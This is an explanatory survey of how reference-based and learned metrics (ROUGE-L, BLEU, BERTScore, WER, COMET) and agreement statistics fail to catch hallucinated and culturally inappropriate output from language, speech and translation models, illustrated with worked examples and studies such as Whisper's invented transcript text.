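# Hallucinated and culturally inappropriate output that automatic metrics miss

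## The errors in question and the scores meant to catch them

Language models write fluently about almost anything, and their fluency is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose someone asks a model for a short story set in Bangladesh, and the model puts its main character in a coffee shop. The grammar is fine and Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a Bangladeshi reader would expect a roadside tea stall, a *tong er dokan*, and the scene would feel wrong. The example comes from *JuICE* (2026), a collection of model-written answers in which readers from four countries marked the cultural errors.

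Developers seldom have a Bangladeshi reader to check every answer, so they rely on automatic metrics, which are scores a computer calculates from the text. An answer like this one can score well, and a false answer can too. These two kinds of failure are different, though they overlap.

### Hallucination

The term "hallucination" came to text generation from computer vision, where it had a fairly positive sense and meant adding plausible detail to a blurred or damaged image. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and much later work starts from this definition. In one of their examples, a news text reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. They call this error intrinsic because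 the summary contradicts its source. They call a hallucination extrinsic when the summary adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, even though the addition may well be true.

Researchers separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to the model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. A summary that repeats its source's mistake is faithful but not factual.

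Researchers disagree about how much of this the word "hallucination" should cover. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, treat factuality as a separate problem. They imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They draw this distinction for a practical reason, since a model can avoid fabrication by declining to answer, whereas only newer information will correct outdated knowledge. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the word more broadly, for fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside evidence. The broader usage seems better for judging scores, since a false answer misleads its reader whatever the training data contained.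 On that usage, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on.

Whether an answer is a hallucination depends on what counts as the truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state in advance which reference world determines what is true, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in the answer is then classed as true, false or unknown, and one false claim makes the answer a hallucination.

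This works well for the Ebola vaccine but badly for the coffee shop, because where a fictional hero sits is not a factual claim, and there is no reference document for where people in Bangladeshi stories should drink.

### Cultural error, thin and thick

A cultural error is content that members of the culture concerned judge false, out of place or inappropriate. Some of these errors are plain mistakes of fact. The literature separates them from the rest by borrowing the distinction between thin and thick description, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed, while a thick description includes what the wink meant, which might be conspiracy, flirtation or a parody of another person's wink.

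*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction between thin and thick to AI. It drew five dimensions from workshops in which South Asian participants discussed generated images of their own cultures, and *JuICE* adapted those dimensions to text. Thin errors are wrong facts that anyone can look up, while thick errors concern fit, connotation, specificity or missing context and take local understanding to see.

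| Category | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Thin | A checkable fact about the culture is false | An answer mentions an undergraduate degree in environmental science at Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada, which offers no such degree |
| Incoherence | Thick | Real elements clash with each other or with the setting | Making traditional snacks appears among the farming activities of an educational garden |
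| Wrong specificity | Thick | The answer draws a concept too widely or too narrowly | An Indonesian text treats "religious activities" and *pengajian*, Islamic study, as the same thing |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | The answer misses what a thing stands for | Jasmine scent announces peace, where many Indonesian readers think of spirits and funerals |
| Missing context | Thick | The answer leaves out something a local reader considers essential | A list of Indonesia's minority religions omits Catholicism and Confucianism |

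The line between the two types is not always clear. The scheme counts the omission in the last row as thick, but a fact-checker could catch it using the list of six religions that Indonesia officially recognises, whereas no such list exists for the smell of jasmine.

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors differently, using seven categories drawn from focus groups and surveys with 24 people in India. It has separate categories for clichés, unlikely scenarios, and factual errors about a place's history or geography, the last of which *JuICE* would class as inaccuracy. One participant objected to a story that served khakhra, a Gujarati snack normally sold ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. Both schemes would cover that error, but their counts for any single category are not comparable.

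### Where the two kinds of error meet and part

An invented custom is both a hallucination and a cultural error. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, had three models translate 60 English arithmetic problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy and adapt them to pupils there. Some of the output turned Easter egg hunts into an activity for Eid, the Muslim festival. This misrepresents what people do at Eid and is out of place in a Muslim child's schoolbook. The arithmetic can still be correct after such a change, so a checker that looked only at the sums would miss the error.

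The same study found Bengali problems for pupils in India that gave prices in taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The taka is real and Bengali speakers use it, but the prompt had named India, so the output was unfaithful to the instruction as well as culturally wrong. Proverbs give another mixed case. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms and proverbs, describes models that changed one word of a well-known saying. In one instance "strictness" became "beating", which distorted the moral. The result still sounds like a proverb, and a reader who did not grow up with the original has little reason to doubt it.

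Hallucination and cultural inappropriateness can each occur without the other. A wrong approval date for a vaccine is a factual error with no particular cultural element. An answer can also be culturally wrong without stating anything false. For example, participants in Pakistan complained to Qadri and colleagues that every man in the generated pictures had a beard. Many Pakistani men do, so each picture was accurate on its own, and a fact-checker reviewing them one by one could pass them all. The participants objected to the set as a whole because it repeated a Western stereotype.

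### Four ways to score an answer

A reference-based metric measures how closely an answer resembles one written in advance. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning. A likelihood-based metric, such as perplexity, uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, on the assumption that improbable text is suspect. Multiple-choice accuracy measures how often the model picks the right answer from a set of options instead of writing its own. The remaining method is grading by a human rater or a language-model judge, which is a model prompted or trained to grade another model's output.

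Graders can score one answer on its own (direct assessment), choose the better of two (pairwise comparison), or mark the exact words that are wrong (span annotation). If a grader gives the Bangladeshi story four out of five, it is unclear whether they noticed the coffee shop unless they also underlined those words.

### Reading the agreement figures

Researchers usually test automatic verdicts against human ones, and the choice of statistic can make the same judge look excellent or mediocre. If a human rater and a language-model judge each mark 10 of 100 answers as faulty, and 5 of those are the same answers, the two agree on 90% of the answers, but the judge has found only half of the ones the human marked.

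| | Judge marks faulty | Judge marks sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Human marks faulty** | 5 | 5 |
| **Human marks sound** | 5 | 85 |

The judge and the human agree on 5 faulty answers and 85 sound ones, so raw agreement is 90%. This is also the judge's accuracy if the human is right. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Recall is the share of faulty answers that the judge flagged, also 5 out of 10, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is also 0.5.

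The 90% comes almost entirely from the sound answers. A judge that approved everything without reading it would score 90% too, with a recall of zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned the same number of marks at random. In the example, both would say "faulty" by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases and "sound" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that approves everything gets 0. If half the answers had been faulty and the judge had marked 50, including 45 that the human also marked, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.8.

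Real judges show the same gap. Claude Opus 4.7 classified single sentences from *JuICE* with an accuracy of 0.85 but a recall of 0.24. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with expert verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the whole drop to chance agreement. Part of it probably has another cause, because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, and correcting for chance alone would not lower agreement this much on labels this balanced.

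How common errors are depends on whether they are counted by sentence or by story. Most sentences have none, but Bhagat and colleagues found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories they tested. A judge that marked all of those stories as containing an error, without reading them, would be right 88% of the time.

Kappa is unstable when almost every item carries the same label, because expected agreement is then close to observed agreement and tiny changes in the labels can change kappa a lot. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, describes this effect, usually called the kappa paradox. If the human and the judge each mark 2 answers in 100 and have one in common, kappa is 0.49. If they have none in common, kappa falls just below zero, although raw agreement drops only from 98% to 96%.

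*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes a more basic objection to kappa, which measures whether two raters are consistent with each other. It argues that where the truth is known, a judge should be assessed on how well it does on both faulty and sound answers, not on its consistency with another rater. This seems right for thin errors, but it assumes a lot for thick ones, because the "truth" is then a human reader's judgement, which another reader from the same town might not share.

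Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. If humans rank four models A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't measure how good they are. A metric could put all four in the right order, with a tau of 1, even if every model made cultural errors such as sending Bangladeshi characters out for coffee.

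### Three positions on the remedy

Some researchers hold that fixed scores, meaning those computed by a set formula, would be good enough if improved. Liu and colleagues come close to this view on hallucination. They propose test worlds, such as games and simulated databases, that specify every fact in advance so that a program can label each claim without human help.

Others propose replacing the fixed scores with language-model judges. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) argues for this in factual question answering, on the grounds that these judges agree with human verdicts much more closely than word-overlap scores do.

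The remaining position is that only people from the community can set the standard, because only they know what a beard or a sari means in a given picture. Qadri and colleagues make most of the argument for this position, though they would keep thin evaluations alongside thick ones.

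## Scoring against a reference answer

The oldest fixed scores compare a model's answer with one that a person wrote in advance. They have lasted mainly because they save time. In *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the metric, Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the main US summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours. A computer can count the words in minutes, so developers can score every version of a model. The results are also repeatable, which is harder to guarantee with a panel of graders or a language-model judge that its maker keeps updating. Anyone can use the formula to work out by hand why an answer got its score. The score is also unaffected by any preference a judge may have for one style of prose over another.

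The scores can also rank whole systems rather well, which was their original purpose. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compared BLEU with human scores for translation systems from a 2018 contest. For six of the seven languages translated into English, the correlation was 0.97 or higher, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For Turkish it was 0.66, though only five systems took part.

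*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 61 people who research or build text-generation systems. Of these, 85% always or often used automatic metrics, and 50% agreed that the metrics were reliable. One respondent called them "still more scalable and objective than human evaluation". Among those who hired online raters, 47% said that a model always or often had to do well on automatic metrics before raters evaluated it. Developers could therefore reject a model that writes well about Bangladesh, but in different words from the reference, before anyone reads its output.

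### How BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore work

BLEU, which dates from 2002, came from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, the program calculates pₙ, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a common word earns nothing extra. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

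BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. If it is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the answer's. The program normally adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, which reduces the effect of unusual sentences.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three of its four words in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares only two and scores 0.5. A count of two-word runs would give them the same score, since each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. If the common subsequence has L words, the reference m words and the answer n words, then:

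recall = L / m

precision = L / n

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

The last line is the usual F1, simplified for this case. Lin's formula has a weight that balances precision and recall, and the summarization contests set it so high that only recall counted. Work on question answering, including *The Illusion of Progress*, uses F1, and the choice matters a lot.

Both metrics need the same words to appear in both texts. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed BERTScore to fix this. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the answer, which is close to 1 when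 two vectors point the same way. It then pairs each token with its most similar counterpart and averages. With xᵢ for the m tokens of the reference and yⱼ for the n tokens of the answer:

recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two adjustments are optional. The first weights each word by the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so rare words count more. The second rescales the score against a baseline b, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, by computing (score − b) / (1 − b). Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

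### A wrong answer that passes and a right one that fails

Suppose the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and another answers "Canberra".

| Answer | Words in answer | Words shared in order | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

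Researchers count an answer as a hallucination if its score falls below a threshold, which for ROUGE-L in this field is usually 0.3. "Sydney" scores well above that, while "Canberra" scores below it. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any value low enough to accept "Canberra" also accepts "Sydney".

BLEU does no better. The shares for the Sydney answer are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which give a score of 0.76. "Canberra" contains no two-word runs, and its brevity penalty is e^(−5), or about 0.007.

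*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) also counts an answer as right if its BERTScore reaches a chosen threshold. A wrong answer can reach it if the wrong word has a similar vector to the right one. Sydney and Canberra, for example, are both Australian cities and occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are likely to be similar. If their similarity were 0.8 and the other five words matched perfectly, the wrong answer would score 0.97. Giving rare words extra weight would lower the score, but only to 0.8 even if the city name had all the weight.

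In practice, the reference is often short and the answer long. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference is just "1813". The reply has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. With a one-word reference, any n-word answer that contains the right word scores 2/(n + 1), so every answer of six words or more fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

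Counting only recall, as the summarization contests did, would raise the Austen answer's score, but it would also give full marks to a list of every year from 1800 to 1900.

### How summarization researchers found the problem

By 2019, summarization researchers had noticed that ROUGE missed false statements. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) checked 200 machine-written news summaries and found factual inconsistencies in 60. One article described a teacher who tackled a teenage gunman, and the summary said that the teacher had opened fire. A summary can make that mistake even if almost all its words are right. They also had five people rate summaries of 100 articles written by 13 systems, and found a correlation of 0.07 between ROUGE-L and the ratings of factual consistency.

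In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. All four systems hallucinated in more than 70% of their summaries. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with ROUGE-L and 0.19 with BERTScore, but 0.43 with an entailment score, which is a model's estimate of whether the article implies the summary.

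The journalists who wrote the references in that study had added background knowledge, and 76.9% of their sentences contained something that the article did not support. Most of it was presumably true, but a metric can't measure faithfulness to an article by comparing output with a reference that isn't faithful to it.

The system with the highest ROUGE score also had the most faithful summaries, but only 26.9% of them were free of hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues still wanted to keep ROUGE alongside entailment, because a system can pass an entailment check by copying the article's first sentence.

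Other studies from the period had similar results. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) found that ROUGE-L had a correlation with human judgements of correctness of 0.24 on one set of news summaries and 0.09 on another, where summaries paraphrased more. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) compared five versions of a system that summarized medical trials. Their ROUGE-L scores were about the same, but a doctor found moderate to strong factual agreement with the reference in 34 to 54 of 100 summaries, depending on the version. At least 88 in every 100 summaries read fluently.

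Low correlations could have many causes, so Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tried a more direct test. They took good sentences and damaged them in one controlled way at a time, for example by changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". Fifteen annotators scored how much each kind of change mattered. The researchers then compared the two drops, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

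deviation = (change in human score) − (change in metric score)

If the human score falls from 1 to 0.2 and the metric's score falls from 1 to 0.95, the deviation is −0.75, and the metric has missed most of the drop in quality. In translation, BERTScore deviated substantially from the annotators when the researchers changed a name or number or inserted a "not". It held up well when they swapped in a different but correct wording. BERTScore therefore partly solved the problem in the imported cars example, but not the one in the wrong capital example.

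### One reference for an open cultural question

A question about Australia's capital has one correct answer, but a scene set in Dhaka can be written well in many ways. Suppose the reference is "They met at a roadside tea stall in Dhaka". A model that writes "They met at a coffee shop in Dhaka" matches six words in order and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.71. A local writer might prefer "Over cha at the tong they started talking", where *cha* is tea and the *tong* is the stall. That sentence matches only one word in order and scores 0.12. The coffee shop sentence scores higher because its wording follows the reference, and it loses few points for the coffee shop, the only part a Bangladeshi reader would object to.

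BERTScore treats similar words as near matches, so it would probably narrow the gap if BERT's vectors for "cha" and "tea" are close. *How Does India Cook Biryani?* (2026) recommends it as "a more nuanced and human-aligned evaluation of generated language". But cultural errors often involve confusing two similar things, and BERTScore would deduct few points for writing "coffee shop" instead of "tea stall", serving a Gujarati snack at the wrong meal, or using taka in place of rupees.

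Thick errors are even harder to express as distance from a reference. Jasmine, for example, is ominous in Indonesia because of its link to funerals. If the reference has no flowers, jasmine lowers the score about as much as roses would, because the comparison includes no information about that link.

Writing more references should help when there are few acceptable answers. Lin's procedure for ROUGE compares the answer with each reference and keeps the best score, so an acceptable answer does well if someone has written something like it. For news summaries, though, Kryściński and colleagues found that the correlation between ROUGE-L and factual consistency was 0.07 with one reference, 0.01 with five and 0.02 with ten. The correlation was already too low for the decline to mean much, but there is no sign that more references helped.

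Another of their experiments suggests why people's references differ so much. They asked five people to mark the important sentences in news articles averaging about 17 sentences. All five agreed on roughly one sentence in every 36 articles. When the readers had three set questions to answer, this rose to one sentence in every four articles. A request to describe a family wedding in Indonesia leaves much more open than a news story does, and whoever writes the reference has to pick a region, a religion and a level of wealth. Evaluators often can't tell who made those choices. Only 18% of respondents to Zhou and colleagues' survey always or often had demographic information about the people who wrote or annotated their datasets.

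### A test on short factual questions

Scoring against a reference should work much better for short factual questions, because most have one right answer of a few words. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this with 200 question-answer pairs. The questions came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and the answers from Mistral, a small open model. Three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as incorrect. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.80). The paper then compared their verdicts with those of ROUGE-L at the 0.3 threshold and of GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

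| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| Language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

Only one set of whole numbers fits these figures for 200 answers. The humans found 70 faulty answers, and each method caught 67 of them. But ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24.

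These counts help resolve a contradiction in the paper. The abstract describes ROUGE as having high recall and very low precision, which matches the table, but the prose next to the table describes it as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. The table is almost certainly right. If its labels were reversed, ROUGE would have passed 167 of the 200 answers, yet on the full set of NQ-Open questions it passed at most 21% of Mistral's answers. In this setting, ROUGE's main fault was marking correct answers as hallucinations, usually because they were long.

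However, to study ROUGE's failures, the researchers picked many pairs on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't represent ordinary answers. Based on the counts, the two methods disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 pairs. ROUGE's precision was 0.401 on this selection and could be quite different on a random sample.

The results for the unselected answers, which have no human labels, depend heavily on format. When the prompt only asked Mistral to be brief, ROUGE passed 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers and the judge passed 39.0%. When the prompt for Llama, another small open model, included five sample questions with short answers, the two figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. This is probably the best evidence in the study for reference-based scoring. When answers have the same form as the reference, counting words can get close to the judge's total at almost no cost. However,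 totals can also match because errors cancel out. On another dataset, SQuAD, ROUGE passed more of Llama's answers than the judge did (22.0% against 18.3%).

BERTScore matched the judge's labels less closely than ROUGE did. Its F1 against those labels, averaged over three datasets and without sample answers, was 0.72 for Llama, compared with 0.81 for ROUGE, and was also lower than ROUGE's for Mistral.

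The judge also had the reference answer in its prompt, so the study compares two ways of using a reference. The judge's advantage is that it can recognize "1813" inside a longer sentence, but this wouldn't supply the missing references for a wedding in Indonesia.

### What faulty labels do to hallucination detectors

ROUGE's mistakes also affect research on hallucination detectors, programs that estimate whether an answer is false without seeing a reference. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled true or false, and many have used ROUGE to make the labels. A detector can then score well by predicting those labels, even when they are wrong.

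The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested six detectors with ROUGE's labels and then with the judge's. Its headline result, a drop of "up to 45.9%", is for a perplexity-based detector applied to Mistral's answers on NQ-Open. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This fall of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, but the paper gets 45.9% by dividing by the lower figure. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, it may be fairer to look at the margin above 0.5, which fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters. This was the largest drop among 36 combinations of detector,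 model and dataset, and in eight of them the detector did better with the judge's labels.

Much of the inflation seems to come from length. Long answers fail the ROUGE threshold almost automatically, so anything that tracks length will agree with ROUGE. The researchers tested this by using answer length alone as a detector on the same NQ-Open answers. Its AUROC was 0.934 with ROUGE's labels, higher than all six real detectors, but only 0.634 with the judge's labels. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent a model's internal states are across several answers to one question, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

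In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers to make the answers longer without adding information. After four rounds of repetition, the AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

The answers that the judge marked wrong also tended to be longer, so the link between length and wrong answers is not purely an artefact of ROUGE. With sample answers in the prompt and the judge's labels used for scoring, the average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral's output. Only one of the six detectors did better, which was semantic entropy at 0.732. It checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning. On Llama's output, length was further behind the best detector, at 0.721 against 0.784.

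## Invented text in machine translation and speech transcription

Like short factual questions, speech transcription should suit reference-based scoring, because the right transcript is whatever the speaker said. The usual score is word error rate (WER), which counts the word changes that would turn the transcript into the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. A perfect transcript scores 0.

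Suppose an interview runs to 10,000 words and the transcript has 500 errors, so its word error rate (WER) is 5%. If the system also adds a 12-word sentence that nobody said, the WER rises to 5.12%. Twelve minor errors, such as "a" for "the", would raise it by the same amount. Even if the invented sentence said that the speaker had hit someone, a developer who chose by WER alone would pick this system over one that scored 5.2% and invented nothing.

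Readers can often correct ordinary transcription mistakes. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence", which most people would recognize as "orchestra violins". A fluent invented sentence is harder to catch without listening to the recording.

### What Whisper added

In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings twice through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers picked out recordings where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand.

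The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". After an unfinished line about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses; and 8% contained false authority, such as links to websites.

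The average recording lengths imply about 189,000 spoken words in total, so if each of the 187 recordings had gained 12 invented words, WER would have risen by only about 1.2 percentage points.

An average rate also doesn't show which speakers are affected most. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of a control group, and the gap remained when researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits. Pauses are a likely cause. On average, 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group.

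The same team later compared six commercial services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), using transcripts from October 2023. They confirmed inventions only in Whisper's output. There were 56 in 6,185 recordings, and 53 of the 56 came from recordings of speakers with aphasia. Yet Whisper had a better WER than most of the other services for speakers without aphasia, so a ranking by WER would not have singled it out. The ranking also depended on how the researchers cleaned the text. Whisper ranked above Amazon's service when they left most stutters and repetitions in, but below it when they took them out.

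Counting only the inserted words isn't enough to detect invented text. Mei and colleagues point out that a transcript that repeats a stuttered word too many times also has many insertions, though the repetition isn't an invented statement.

### Later versions and recordings without speech

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of them. Chance can't explain such a large drop, because most recordings that had led to invented text in April had done so again in May. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they found one new case of invented text.

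They also ran the 187 recordings through competing services, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test was weak because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, and other systems might fail on different ones. Newer systems do have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%.

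WER can't measure text invented when nobody speaks, because the number of reference words (N) is zero and the formula is undefined. The usual benchmarks of spoken sentences therefore leave this case out. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts how often the system writes anything. It cites an earlier experiment, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on a different set of clips, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of clips.

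Aparin and colleagues cut their rate of invented text to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activations, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss. If developers can remove most invented text with little change in WER on speech, then WER on speech is a poor measure of how much text a model invents.

Whisper's tendency to invent text may also spread to other speech models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. These models don't necessarily inherit the whole problem, since *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

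### How a learned translation metric works

Many developers score translations with COMET, a metric that learns from human ratings instead of counting matching words. Each training example has a source sentence, a machine translation, a human reference and a human score for the translation. A multilingual language model turns each of the three texts into a vector, and a further network predicts the human score from the vectors. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

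loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted score − human score)²

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMET-22 was trained mainly on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019 by WMT, an annual translation contest. A related metric, CometKiwi, doesn't need a reference translation.

This training does little to make the metric penalize rare errors. Suppose one example in 1,000 contains invented text, and the metric scores it 0.5 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Such examples add 0.5² / 1,000, or 0.00025, to the loss. An error of 0.1 on all the other examples adds about 0.01, 40 times as much, so training mostly makes the metric more accurate on ordinary translations.

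Wrong names and numbers are also hard to detect. If a translation changes 1999 to 1989, the rest of the sentence stays the same, and a vector representing the whole sentence may hardly change. BERTScore had the same weakness in the tests by Sai and colleagues. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which develops a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation, treats swapped names and distorted numbers as separate challenges because swapped names leave the text fluent and distorted numbers are subtle.

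There is more direct evidence on detached text, which is fluent output that has lost its connection to the source. Lavie and colleagues report on CoDrift, a set of 3,326 test items whose translations begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant material. The learned metrics CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. Language models may make detached text harder to catch than older translation systems did. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) observes that the models' additions may be only partly detached from the source.

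Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, which they defined as those a human rater scored below 10 out of 100. In some languages, many of these were in the wrong dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic where the task required Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters where it required Cyrillic. The table gives each method's F1 as a percentage, using the score threshold that worked best for that method.

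| Method | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| BERTScore | 84 | 51 | 50 | 36 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| Control that reads only the source | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

COMET-22's score on Arabic is less impressive than it looks, because a control that has no access to the translation still scores 76. Catastrophic translations were so common in Arabic that flagging every translation would score about the same. In Serbian, where they were rare, COMET-22 did far worse than the second rater. The Icelandic figures call for caution because two humans often disagreed about which translations were catastrophic, and COMET-22 came close to their level of agreement.

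### Alibaba's test set

Wu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University (2025) built HalloMTBench, a test set of invented and otherwise unfaithful translations, which they describe in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*. They had four commercial models translate about 4 million English texts into 11 languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three language-model judges checked these for text in the wrong language, untranslated text, repetition and added information. A team of five professional linguists then reviewed the translations that at least two judges had flagged. The final set has 5,435 confirmed cases. In one, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence saying the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

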